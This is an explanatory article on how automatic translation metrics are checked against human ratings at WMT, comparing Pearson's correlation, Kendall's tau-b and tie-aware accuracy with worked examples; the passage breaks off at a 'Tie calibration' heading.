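# Pearson correlation, Kendall's tau-b and mean absolute error in the segment-level evaluation of automatic metrics

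## How is an automatic metric checked against human ratings?

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of a piece of generated text, such as a translated paragraph. Developers rely on these metrics because human raters are slow and expensive. To check whether a metric is reliable, researchers collect human ratings of the same texts and measure how closely the metric's scores agree with them, a test called meta-evaluation. The practice developed in machine translation, especially at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly meeting whose organisers run competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that score them.

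Researchers use the word "metric" both for the program under test and for the statistic that tests it. For example, the task description that WMT (2025) issued to competitors lists Pearson's r and Kendall's τ as "secondary metrics". *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by calling the program an "auto-rater" and the statistic a "meta-metric". Below, "metric" always means the program, and the statistic is called an "agreement measure".

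### Kinds of metric

The simplest metrics count overlap between an output and a reference, which is a translation of the same source, usually by a professional. BLEU, from 2002, counts how many of the short word sequences in the output also occur in the reference, and it lowers the score of outputs that are too short. A related metric, chrF, counts character sequences instead. These metrics measure meaning only as far as the wording reflects it. Lavie and colleagues illustrate their competition with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the output "I don't speak Spanish!". Half of the output's words match the correct translation, "We don't speak Italian", although the speaker and the language are both wrong.

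COMET-22 is a neural metric trained on human ratings from earlier WMT competitions. It uses a pretrained language model to convert the source, the output and the reference into vectors, then computes a score from them. It can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give a score. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe one they entered in WMT's 2026 competition. It sends segments to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in batches of up to 20 and asks only for a quality score for each, without a list of errors or a justification. It does this without a reference translation, which translation researchers call "quality estimation". This is the only option when nobody has yet translated the text by hand.

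Automatic metrics use different scales. MetricX-24 predicts error on a scale from 0 to 25, so lower is better, while CometKiwi-XL runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) flips the sign of one and standardises both so that they can be combined. A human rating of 80 out of 100 has no obvious equivalent on either scale.

### The table of scores

The data for one language pair form a table. Each of N translation systems translates the same M source segments, where a segment is the unit that receives one score. Each cell holds the human rating of one output and its score from the metric under test. The WMT (2026) test file has the same layout, with the outputs of N named systems for each source item, for which competitors return N scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, a 2026 paper that reuses WMT data from 2022 to 2024, also describes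 the older sets this way, with a human score and a score from every metric for each system's output on each input.

Up to 2024 a segment was a single sentence. Since 2025 it has been a longer passage, closer to a paragraph. In the 2025 English–Japanese data, segments run from 10 to 120 words. Lavie and colleagues, trying to explain why their results differed from those of earlier years, point out that longer segments mean fewer segments for each language pair.

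The small table below uses invented numbers. In each cell the human rating comes first and the metric's score second, both out of 100.

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 / 88 | 70 / 82 | 90 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| System B | 85 / 90 | 80 / 78 | 75 / 72 | 80 / 80 |
| System C | 60 / 70 | 75 / 80 | 60 / 60 | 65 / 70 |

A system-level test uses only the last column, where the metric does very well. It puts the three systems in the right order and gets two of the averages exactly right. A segment-level test uses the individual cells, where the same metric does badly. It gets four of the nine pairs within the three segments the wrong way round, including all three on segment 2, where it reverses the human order. These errors cancel in the averages. Real metrics can also do well at one level and badly at the other. At WMT in 2025, GPT-4.1 as a judge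 shared first place at the system level but ranked far down the list at the segment level.

WMT used the arithmetic mean of a metric's segment scores as its system score unless a team supplied its own system scores. For BLEU and chrF, which have their own ways of scoring a whole test set, this mean is only a substitute for the metric's own system score.

Having humans rate every cell is expensive, so organisers leave some empty. In 2025, with around 20 systems per language pair, annotators rated only the half of the source segments on which the systems' translations differed most, so each column was either full or empty. WMT (2026) announced "dynamic sampling" of systems for 2026 instead. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*: if the aim is to find the best system, new ratings should go mostly to systems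 that currently rank high, since further ratings of a clearly weak system add little information. The empty cells are then mostly in the rows of the weak systems. To keep averages fair when the rated segments differ in difficulty, they estimate the missing cells from a quality value for each system plus a difficulty value for each segment. Another drawback, for someone testing a metric, is that such a table offers more comparisons among good translations, which are hard to tell apart, and fewer between good and bad ones.

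### What people do with segment scores

A buyer choosing between translation systems needs only system-level scores. Segment-level scores matter when a decision depends on a single output.

One such decision is which of several candidate translations to keep. Gowda (2026) compressed a language model to make it cheaper to run, had it produce four translations of each text, and kept the one that a metric scored highest, which improved the compressed system. Kanojia and colleagues did this on a larger scale to build substitute references for WMT. They had up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents and at first picked the one with the best average rank under two metrics. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, where it mistook Indonesian for Malay, but the rest were real errors, many of them fluent Russian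 where the task called for Kazakh. Only an explicit penalty for the wrong language fixed the problem. Selection by metric also makes later comparisons less reliable. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, a 2025 report that ranks systems by automatic scores alone, warns that its ranking may favour systems that had already used metrics to pick their outputs.

Filtering is the other common use. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies reference-free scores as a way to assess low-quality translations in very large collections of paired text. WMT (2026) added a competition for detecting error-free segments, which a publisher could release without further human work.

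Choosing among candidates requires a metric to rank translations of the same source correctly, so scoring all translations of a difficult source too low does no harm. A filter applies one cutoff to every translation, so the same fault makes it reject good ones. A metric that works well as a filter may also still be poor at choosing among candidates. Across the full pool of candidates that Kanojia and colleagues assembled, three metrics agreed closely with one another, but mainly because each separated usable translations from broken ones. They agreed much less about which usable translation was best.

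### The human scales

Direct assessment (DA) is the simplest form of human rating. The annotator reads a translation and gives it one number from 0 to 100.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a human rating, despite its name, and is calculated from individual errors rather than an overall impression. Expert annotators mark every error in the output with its category and severity, and fixed weights determine the score. In the version that WMT used in 2025, a minor error subtracts 1 point, a major error 5, and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so an output with two ordinary minor errors and one major error scores −7. Scores have no lower limit, so six major errors give −30, which is worse than the fixed −25 for a segment that the system failed to translate at all. The highest possible score is 0, which an output receives whenever the annotator finds no errors. Good systems therefore produce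 many ties at the top of the scale, which complicate any measure that works by comparing order.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines elements of each. The annotator marks minor and major errors without categorizing them, then sets a slider between 0 and 100, with 33 as the guide value for "flawed" and 66 for "good". The score isn't calculated from the marks, which are there to make the annotator look closely before rating. In 2025 WMT used ESA for fourteen language pairs and MQM for two, so a metric entered for all of them was checked against two human scales in the same competition.

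WMT moved to contrastive ESA for 2026. The annotator sees three systems' translations of the same document side by side, marks the errors in each, and rates each from 0 to 100. The protocol, described in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), allows only multiples of five, which leaves 21 possible scores and makes exact ties more likely than with a free slider. The protocol also defines the scores in more detail. A score of 85 or above means the translation conveys the full meaning and needs little or no proofreading, and a score of 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision.

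Showing annotators several translations of a segment at once is meant to help them use errors spotted in one to find errors in the next, and to save them from rereading the source each time. Zouhar and colleagues tested this with professional translators on 97 English–Japanese segments. Time per output fell from 77.8 seconds with one translation shown to 53.7 seconds with three, and the average gap between two annotators' ratings of the same output fell from 20 points to 17. A fourth translation brought no further gain. The ratings do influence one another slightly, since an output scored about half a point lower on average when shown beside a stronger one.

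These results come from a single language pair, and 17 points is still a large disagreement, nearly the difference between the best and worst of the experiment's ten sets of translations, which averaged 83.2 and 64.5. Averaging over many segments smooths out most of that disagreement, but it remains in the single cells of the table that a segment-level test uses.

Changing the human rating scale also causes problems for metrics tuned to the old one. Garland and Berger had only ESA ratings from earlier years and could not know where the cutoff between error-free and faulty would fall under the new protocol. They therefore preferred prompts whose results changed little when the cutoff moved, even when other prompts had higher peak performance on the old data.

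### Three ways to measure agreement

Each cell of the table holds two numbers, and the tester still has to reduce the table to one figure per metric. Pearson's correlation measures how closely a plot of the metric's scores against the human ratings follows a straight line. Kendall's tau-b compares outputs in pairs and measures how much the metric and the humans agree on which is better. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the metric's score and the human rating, in rating points. In the invented table above, it is about 5.4.

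The choice of measure varies. In 2025, WMT's main segment-level measure was a form of pairwise accuracy that also credits correctly predicted ties. It kept Pearson's r and Kendall's tau as secondary measures, computed within each source segment and then averaged. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar competition for spoken language, chose tau-b for the segment level. Zouhar and colleagues used mean absolute error to compare annotators with each other, which is straightforward because annotators share a scale. A metric that runs from 0 to 1, or from 25 down to 0, must first be converted to the scale of the human ratings.

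## What does Pearson's correlation measure?

Pearson's correlation, written r, depends on how far each score lies from the average on its own scale, so the metric's scores and the human ratings can have different units.

### The formula

Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, gives the formula for n outputs, where x is the metric's score for an output and y is the human rating:

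r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / ( √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · √Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two sets of scores. For each output, the top of the fraction multiplies the metric's deviation from its average by the humans' deviation from theirs. The product is positive if both scores are on the same side of their averages and negative if they are on opposite sides. The bottom of the fraction is the overall spread of the two sets, and dividing by it removes the units.

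The invented table in the previous section has nine outputs, with an average human rating of 76.7 and an average metric score of 78.3. System A's translation of segment 1 has a rating of 95 and a score of 88, so its deviations from the averages are 18.3 and 9.7, and their product is 177. The same system's translation of segment 2 has a below-average rating (70) and an above-average score (82), so its product is negative, −24. The nine products add up to 790 and the denominator is about 940, so r is 0.84.

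Three of the nine outputs supply 622 of that 790. System C's translation of segment 3, the lowest on both scales, supplies 306, while System B's translation of segment 2, which is close to average on both, contributes −1. Because the formula multiplies deviations, an output twice as far from average on both scales counts four times as much, and mistakes among outputs near the average have little effect on r. This partly explains why r is as high as 0.84 here even though the metric puts four of the nine pairs within segments in the wrong order.

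The square of r is the share of the variation in human ratings explained by a straight-line prediction from the metric's scores. In the invented table it is 71%, far more than real metrics achieve on single outputs. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, calculated r over all the English–German outputs from WMT's 2024 competition at once. The best metric, XCOMET, reached 0.46 (21% of the variation), and BLEU reached 0.15 (about 2%).

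### Shifting and stretching the scores

Suppose humans rate three outputs 90, 70 and 50, and a metric scores them 50, 30 and 10. Every score is 40 points too low, but the metric's average is also 40 points lower, so the deviations from the average match the humans' and r is exactly 1. Multiplying all the metric's scores by a positive number doesn't change r either, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. A metric that compressed the whole human scale into the range from 45 to 55 could still have r = 1. Multiplying by a negative number only reverses the sign of r.

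Pearson's correlation doesn't require a metric to use the same scale as the annotators, which Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015) count as an advantage in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*. It is a drawback for a filter with a fixed cutoff. If a metric's scores were 40 points too low, a publisher who accepted only scores of 85 or more would reject everything. WMT's 2026 competition for finding error-free segments avoids the problem by asking each team to supply a cutoff on its own metric's scale.

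### Range and the shape of the scores

The value of r always lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 only if every point lies on a rising straight line, and −1 only if every point lies on a falling one. A value of 0 means no linear relation, though there may be another kind. For example, a metric that gave its highest scores to middling translations could have r = 0. If all the ratings or all the scores are equal, the denominator is zero and r is undefined.

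Pearson's r reaches 1 only if the gaps between the metric's scores are also proportional to the gaps between the human ratings. For example, if five outputs have MQM scores of 0, −1, −2, −5 and −25 and a metric scores them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the order is perfect but r is only 0.82, because the metric's scores are evenly spaced while four of the human ratings are close together and the fifth is far away. A metric with the same order and proportional gaps would reach 1, even though both metrics would rank every pair of outputs the same way.

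Lavie and colleagues describe a team at WMT 2025 that normalised the raw scores of COMET-22 by rank within each language pair, deliberately changing their distribution in the hope of a better correlation. In the official segment-level test, which depends on the order of the scores, the altered scores and the organisers' own run of COMET-22 both got 0.539. Pearson's r would generally differ between the two.

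### Outliers

Because large deviations carry so much weight, a single extreme output can determine the value of r. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) illustrate this in *Ties Matter* with an invented metric whose scores have a roughly linear relationship with the human ratings. Adding one point at (100, 100), far from the rest, raises r to 0.99, because the other points now form a small cluster and a line from that cluster to the new point fits almost perfectly. Kendall's tau for the same data is 0.82, and the new output affects it only by adding one pair with each of the other outputs.

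A single outlier can produce a high correlation when there are few outputs. Suppose a metric is useless on n outputs, with r = 0, and we add one output that lies d standard deviations from the average on both scales, in the same direction. The correlation becomes d² / (d² + n + 1). With 20 outputs and d = 10, r rises to 0.83. With 1,000 outputs, the same outlier raises it to only 0.09.

Small groups are therefore risky, and WMT's secondary use of Pearson's r involves many of them because it calculates r separately for the roughly 20 translations of each source segment. Dilanni and Deutsch point to segments where every translation is perfect except for one with an insignificant error. Stretching the rating scale doesn't change r, so human ratings of −1 for that translation and 0 for the rest give the same r as ratings of −25 and 0, and the insignificant error counts as much as a failed translation.

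Small groups, however, limit the effect of an extreme score. Dilanni and Deutsch tested this with English–German MQM ratings, most of which lie between −25 and 0, though the lowest is −100. They replaced one randomly chosen score in a copy of the ratings with increasingly extreme values, and correlated the copy with the original. The correlation over all outputs at once was vulnerable to this change, but the average of the per-segment correlations was more robust because the change affected only one segment. They worry less about outliers than about random noise, because a tester can usually find extreme scores by looking at the data and then limit them to a maximum or minimum.

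The best-known evidence on outliers concerns whole systems rather than single outputs. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, recalculated system-level correlations from WMT's 2019 competition after removing systems whose human ratings were far from the rest. For English–German there were 22 systems, two of them outliers:

| Metric | r with all 22 systems | r without the two outliers |
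|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

With all the systems included, BLEU looks almost as good as ESIM, a trained neural metric. YiSi-2, which compares the output with the source instead of a reference, owes its respectable correlation of 0.92 entirely to its low score for one very bad system, and it could not rank the other 20.

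An outlier can also lower a metric's correlation. In the English–Russian data, YiSi-2 wrongly gave a high score to a poor system and had r = −0.77, which rose to 0.13 when Mathur and colleagues removed that system. Removing outliers also raised BLEU's correlation for Gujarati–English from 0.83 to 0.97. The outlier in these cases is a real error by the metric, so reporting only the correlation without it hides a fault. For the same reason, Mathur and colleagues identified outliers from the human ratings alone. They removed a system if its distance from the median rating was more than 2.5 times an estimate of the spread that outliers barely influence.

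In a segment-level test with thousands of outputs, no single output has this much influence, but a group of broken outputs can, like those among the candidates that Kanojia and colleagues collected.

### Curved relations

A metric can put every output in the right order and still have a low r if its scores rise faster in one part of the scale than in another. Suppose ten outputs have human ratings of 10, 20, 30, up to 100. If the metric's score is the square of the rating, the relationship is only slightly curved and r is 0.97. If the score doubles with each step of ten points, r falls to 0.80. Kendall's tau is 1 in both cases.

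Deutsch and colleagues compare two invented metrics. One has a noisy but roughly linear relationship with human scores. The other ranks the segments in the same order as the human scores, but the relationship is curved. Pearson's r is much higher for the noisy metric, while Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation are higher for the curved one. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of scores.

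Something similar happens with real metrics. Wei divided Chinese–English translations from WMT's 2017 competition into thirds by human rating and compared their sentence-level BLEU scores. The scores of bad and average translations overlapped heavily, while those of good translations were more distinct. BLEU therefore rises little over the lower part of the human rating scale and more steeply at the top.

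A curved relation between scores and ratings does no harm when someone uses the scores to pick the best of several candidates, but it can lead to wrong results when someone averages them. With the metric whose score doubles every ten rating points, a system with outputs rated 100 and 40 gets a higher average score than a system with two outputs rated 80, even though its average rating is 70 rather than 80. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting both Pearson and Kendall when both the straight-line relation and the order matter.

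### Restricted range

The value of r also depends on how much the tested outputs differ in quality. Suppose a metric's score rises linearly with the human rating, plus a random error of constant size. Then r is high when the outputs differ widely in quality, because the error is small compared with those differences, and low when the outputs are similar enough for the error to hide the differences.

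If a tester keeps only outputs from a narrower range of human ratings, the new correlation is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

where k is the new standard deviation of the human ratings divided by the old one. Under the root, 1 − r² stands for the metric's random error, which stays the same, and r²k² stands for the part of its scores that follows the human ratings, which shrinks with the range. If r is 0.60 and the spread halves, the new value is 0.30 / √(0.64 + 0.09), or 0.35. If the spread doubles instead, r rises to 0.83. The metric's accuracy is the same in all three cases.

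The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line over the whole range, that the random error is equally large at every level of quality, and that the tester selects outputs by their human ratings. These assumptions hold only roughly for real metrics. If BLEU distinguishes among good translations better than among bad ones, as Wei's data suggest, its r among good translations would fall less than the formula predicts.

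Pearson correlations are therefore comparable across test settings only if the spread of translation quality is similar. This weakens one argument for Pearson's r, which is that its values are absolute, as Wei describes them, and so comparable across settings. The same problem affects Graham and colleagues' suggestion that testers could use absolute ratings to evaluate metrics on only the best 20% of translations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the best fifth is 0.47 times that of the full set, so a metric with r = 0.48 over all translations would drop to about 0.25 without being any less accurate. In *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Bojar and Graham (2018) acknowledge more generally that a test is harder for metrics when all the translation systems perform similarly, and may be easier when their quality varies widely.

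System-level results from 2019 illustrate this, though the samples are very small. The organisers of that year's competition repeatedly dropped the weakest systems and recalculated r. For seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell, and it was near zero or negative when only the best four systems were left. One possible explanation was that metrics fail on high-quality translations.

Mathur and colleagues checked this by moving a window of fixed size along the list of systems, from worst to best, and found no consistent trend in the correlation as quality changed. With a window of four systems, the correlation was extremely unstable. For German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. They suggest that the correlation depends instead on how close the systems are to one another. A narrow range can explain a correlation near zero,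 but the formula shows that it cannot change the sign, so the −1 is best explained by chance.

WMT plans to collect most of its 2026 human ratings on the leading systems, which also narrows the range of quality. A lower r than in 2025 wouldn't by itself mean that metrics had become worse.

### Why WMT adopted Pearson's r and later dropped it

In 2014, WMT replaced Spearman's correlation, which penalises a metric heavily for swapping systems that are almost equal, with Pearson's r as its main system-level measure. At the segment level, WMT continued to use pairs of translations. Annotators ranked five translations of the same source from best to worst, which gave ten pairs. The organisers took the number of pairs that the metric ordered correctly, subtracted the number it ordered wrongly, divided by the total, and called the result Kendall's tau.

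Graham and colleagues objected that this was not Kendall's tau in the usual sense, which compares all the pairs in a single ranking. WMT had thousands of separate rankings of five translations, and they often contradicted one another. In the 2013 data, for example, annotators compared the same two Czech–English translations twelve times. Four judgements favoured one translation, two favoured the other, and six were ties. The organisers left out ties, so even the best possible metric would match four of the remaining judgements and contradict two. Over whole language pairs, such contradictions lowered the highest possible score from 1 to between 0.87 and 0.92.

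Leaving out ties removed 24% of all judgements in 2013, so metrics got no credit for recognising translations of equal quality. There was also no established way to test whether one metric was significantly better than another, and Pearson's r made such a test possible. Most of these serious problems came from the human data and how WMT used it, rather than from comparing pairs.

Graham and colleagues proposed replacing the rankings with an average of many direct ratings. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who used a slider to rate how well each output expressed the meaning of the reference. To find out how many ratings each translation needed, they collected two independent sets of ratings for 280 Spanish–English translations. The two sets correlated at 0.41 with one rating per translation, 0.91 with 15, and 0.97 with 40. They settled on a minimum of 15.

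They then collected ratings for 840 Spanish–English translations from the 2013 competition and calculated Pearson's r for the competition's eleven metrics. METEOR, which compares the output with a reference, had the highest value, 0.484. It had 0.324 under the old statistic. Ten of the eleven had higher values than before, and TerrorCat had 0.313 both times. Graham and colleagues concluded that metrics were better than people had thought.

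The numbers don't support this very well, because r and tau are on different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.48 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.32, almost exactly METEOR's earlier tau. The order of the metrics did change, however. SimpBLEU-R fell from first place to seventh, and TerrorCat from third to last. It isn't clear why, since Graham and colleagues had changed both the human judgements and the agreement measure. They note that they had also changed the task, because the old statistic compared only translations of the same source, while their Pearson correlation covered the whole test set.

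WMT tried the new method in 2016 for translation into English and from English into Russian, alongside the old rankings. In *Results of the WMT16 Metrics Shared Task*, Bojar, Graham and colleagues (2016) describe Pearson's r as "principled" and the earlier measure as a "non-standard" Kendall's tau. The choice of method made little difference that year. The two methods' results correlated at 0.92 on average across languages, and the top metric under the old method was always among the winners under the new one. Bojar and colleagues warned that there might be too few annotators to use the new method for translation out of English.

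A shortage of ratings forced WMT to go back to pairs of translations for some languages in 2017 and for all of them in 2018, when it could not collect 15 ratings per translation. No new argument against Pearson's r played a part in the change. To turn the ratings they had into pairs, Ma and colleagues took two translations of the same source and kept the pair only if the ratings differed by more than 25 points, so that one translation was probably better than the other. For German–English this left 77,811 of 192,702 pairs. They then applied a variant of the old formula, which Graham, a co-author of the 2018 results, had criticised three years earlier.

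By 2025 the organisers had other reasons for preferring order-based measures. Lavie and colleagues write that these measures assume the least about the shapes of the two score distributions, while Pearson's r assumes a constant slope and can depend too much on outliers. They cite Mathur and colleagues on outliers. That evidence is about whole systems, but the toy case and the noise test show the same weakness for single outputs. The example with squared ratings shows that the constant slope is a smaller problem when the curve is mild. With order-based measures, the organisers also did not have to normalise scores from dozens of metrics and two human scales.

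WMT has not permanently settled which correlation to use. Its task description for 2026 says only that metrics will be ranked by their correlation with human scores. Dilanni and Deutsch want a measure that accounts for the size of differences, and propose applying Pearson's formula to the differences in score between translations of the same source. They object that counting pairs gives a slight preference between two nearly equal translations the same weight as a preference for a good translation over a useless one.

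## What does Kendall's tau-b measure, and what do ties do to it?

Kendall's tau-b runs from −1 to 1, like Pearson's r, but depends only on the order of the scores. Maurice Kendall introduced tau in 1938 and described tau-b, which adjusts for ties, in 1945.

### Counting pairs

To calculate tau-b, a tester compares the outputs two at a time. Among n outputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair belongs to one of five classes:

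| Class | Human ratings | Metric's scores |
|---|---|---|
| C (concordant) | different | different, in the same order |
| D (discordant) | different | different, in the opposite order |
| Tₕ | equal | different |
| Tₘ | different | equal |
| Tₕₘ | equal | equal |

The 1938 version, now called tau-a, divides the surplus of concordant pairs by the number of all pairs:

tau-a = (C − D) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ)

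If there are no ties, a value of 0.30 means that the metric ordered 65% of the pairs correctly and 35% wrongly. Random scores give 0 on average. Ties add to the denominator but never to the numerator, so even a metric that copied the human ratings exactly would get less than 1 if some of those ratings were equal.

Tau-b removes this problem with a smaller denominator:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ))

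The first bracket counts the pairs with different metric scores, and the second counts the pairs with different human ratings. Pairs tied in both the metric scores and the human ratings don't appear in the formula, so a metric that copied the human ratings would get exactly 1.

The invented table in the first section has nine outputs and therefore 36 pairs. The humans tied two of the pairs (two outputs are rated 75 and two are rated 60), and the metric tied none. Of the other 34 pairs, the metric ordered 28 correctly and six wrongly, so tau-b is 22 / √(36 × 34), or 0.63. Pearson's r for the same table was 0.84. A gap of this size is typical. For normally distributed scores without ties, tau equals (2/π) · arcsin r, which gives 0.63 when r is 0.84.

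### Order without distance

Any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves every pair in the same class. Tau-b therefore does not change when a developer squares a metric's positive scores, takes their logarithms or replaces them with ranks. In the invented table, the metric's lowest score is 60, for System C's translation of segment 3. Lowering that score to 0 changes no pair's class, so tau-b stays at 0.63, while Pearson's r falls from 0.84 to 0.66.

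The size of a mistake doesn't affect tau-b either, which is why Dilanni and Deutsch object to counting pairs. If most of the translations in a test are nearly equal, tau-b depends mainly on differences that few readers would notice.

### Human ties put the maximum below 1

Deutsch and colleagues used the MQM ratings from WMT's 2022 competition, in which human raters gave equal scores to 53% of the translation pairs for English–German and 42% to 44% for the other two language pairs. Error-free translations alone can produce such rates. If seven of ten translations of a segment are perfect, 21 of the 45 pairs (47%) are ties.

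Most trained metrics, on the other hand, output a decimal number and almost never give two different translations the same score. Suppose the humans tie a share t of N pairs, and a metric that never ties puts all the other pairs in the right order. Then C is (1 − t)N, D and Tₘ are zero, and Tₕ is tN. The formula becomes

tau-b = (1 − t)N / √(N · (1 − t)N) = √(1 − t)

This perfect ordering gets only 0.69 with 53% ties and 0.75 with 44%. A metric that orders a share p of the untied pairs correctly gets (2p − 1) · √(1 − t), so a metric that orders three quarters of them correctly gets 0.50 on data without ties and 0.34 on the English–German data. Tau-b values from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the human scores tie about equally often in both.

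The ceiling also depends on how the ties are spread across segments. When testers calculate tau-b within each source segment and then average the results, the highest possible average is the mean of the segments' ceilings. If half the segments have no ties and the other half have 80% ties, the highest possible average is 0.72. If every segment had 40% ties, which is the same average share, it would be 0.77.

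A coarse human scale has the same effect. If raters only pass or fail each output, and half of a large set passes, about half the pairs are ties and tau-b's ceiling is 0.71. Tau-c, a 1953 variant for comparing two scales with different numbers of values, can reach 1 in this case, but only because passes and fails are equally common.

All metrics that never tie have the same maximum tau-b, so comparisons among them are fair, but comparisons with a metric that does tie are less so. Deutsch and colleagues give a small example. The humans rate six outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric m1 gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and metric m2 gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

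| | C | D | Tₕ | Tₘ | Tₕₘ | tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 / √(9 × 9) = 0.78 |
| m2 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 / √(15 × 9) = 0.77 |

The two values are almost the same, although m1 gets one pair out of 15 wrong and m2 gets six wrong. The six ties that m1 gets right add nothing to the numerator of its tau-b and only keep the denominator small.

It is debatable whether m2 made six mistakes. If it scored two translations 0.8412 and 0.8413, nobody would take that to mean one is better. Someone picking the best of the six outputs would choose correctly with m2 and wrongly with m1. But m1 is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a new translation is any better than the old one, because m2 always reports a difference.

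### Groups in which everything ties

If the humans give every translation of a segment the same rating, C, D and Tₘ are all zero, so the second bracket is zero and tau-b is undefined. Tau-b is also undefined if the metric gives every translation the same score, because the first bracket is then zero. Software returns "NaN" (not a number) in both cases, and testers who average over segments usually leave the segment out.

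When the human ratings for a segment are all equal, the segment is dropped for every metric, so the test can't penalise a metric that gives a lower score to one of ten perfect translations. It is worse when a metric's own scores are all equal, because the segment is then dropped only for that metric, and the metrics' averages cover different sets of segments. A metric can also raise its average by giving the same score to every translation of a difficult segment.

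In the invented table, tau-b is 0.33 for segment 1, −1 for segment 2 and 1 for segment 3, which averages 0.11. If the metric had given all three translations of segment 2 the same score, tau-b would have been undefined for that segment. Dropping the segment would have raised the average to 0.67, while counting it as 0 would have raised it to 0.44. The increase to 0.44 is reasonable, because the metric would no longer rank three pairs in the wrong order.

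### How WMT counted ties from 2010 to 2022

WMT several times changed the formula it called Kendall's tau. The early versions all left out pairs that humans tied and differed only in how they treated pairs that the metric tied. Suppose humans score the two translations differently in each of 100 pairs, and a metric that never ties ranks 65 pairs correctly and 35 incorrectly. On 20 of these pairs its ranking is no better than chance, with ten right and ten wrong. The last column of the table below gives the result if the metric ties those 20 pairs instead.

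| Version | Formula | No ties | 20 guesses become ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2012 | (C − D − Tₘ) / (C + D + Tₘ) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 2014 | (C − D) / (C + D + Tₘ) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ)) | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The 2010 formula treats a tie as a mistake, so guessing gives a better expected score than tying. In 2013 the organisers decided that this was too harsh and left out the metric's ties. *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task* (Macháček and Bojar, 2014) explains that they regretted the change because a metric could raise its score by tying the difficult pairs. Their 2014 formula puts the ties back into the denominator, so that tying a pair has the same expected result as guessing at random. Tau-b falls between the 2013 and 2014 formulas, because a pair tied by the metric is left out of only one of the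 two factors in its denominator. It therefore still slightly rewards tying difficult pairs.

These differences hardly mattered in 2014, because few metrics produced many ties. For translation into English, METEOR averaged 0.341 under the 2010 formula, 0.354 under the 2014 formula and 0.359 under the 2013 formula, which implies it gave tied scores to only about 1.4% of the pairs that humans had ordered. The winner, DiscoTK-party-tuned, got 0.386 under all three, so it had practically no ties.

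Macháček and Bojar also considered giving metrics credit for ties that match the humans' ties. Their trial formula was (C − D + Tₕₘ) divided by the number of all pairs, where Tₕₘ is the number of shared ties. With this formula, DiscoTK-party-tuned's score fell to 0.306, which put it behind BEER at 0.318 and METEOR at 0.317. They rejected the formula because it rewarded metrics for producing ties in uncertain cases, since a tie could never lower the score and had a good chance of matching the humans. A useless metric that gave every translation the same score would get a result equal to the humans' tie rate, which would have placed it among the best metrics of 2013.

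WMT kept the 2014 formula for a short time. In 2017 it went back to counting a metric's ties as mistakes, and by 2022 it was using tau-b.

### Counting a correct tie as correct

By 2023 some metrics did tie often. One of them was GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts the language model GPT-4 for a quality score and tends to get the same few round numbers back. Deutsch and colleagues took up the idea that Macháček and Bojar had rejected and proposed tie-aware pairwise accuracy, written acc_eq:

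acc_eq = (C + Tₕₘ) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ)

acc_eq is the share of all pairs on which the metric and the human ratings agree, either on the order or on a tie. It runs from 0 to 1. In the example with six outputs, m1 gets 14/15, or 0.93, and m2 gets 9/15, or 0.60, so the large difference between them is now visible. If neither the metric nor the human ratings contain ties, tau equals 2 · acc_eq − 1, so the two measures contain the same information.

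The old objection applies to acc_eq too. A metric that gives every output the same score ties every pair, so C is zero and acc_eq is Tₕₘ divided by the number of pairs, which is the proportion of pairs that the humans tied. On the 2022 English–German data, this constant metric gets 0.534. A metric that never ties but correctly orders every pair that the humans didn't tie gets only 0.466, and one that scores at random without ties gets about 0.23.

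Without some correction, then, acc_eq would rank a metric that gives every translation the same score above one that orders them perfectly but never ties. Most trained metrics would do badly because their decimal scores rarely tie, which has little to do with how well they assess translations.

### Tie calibration

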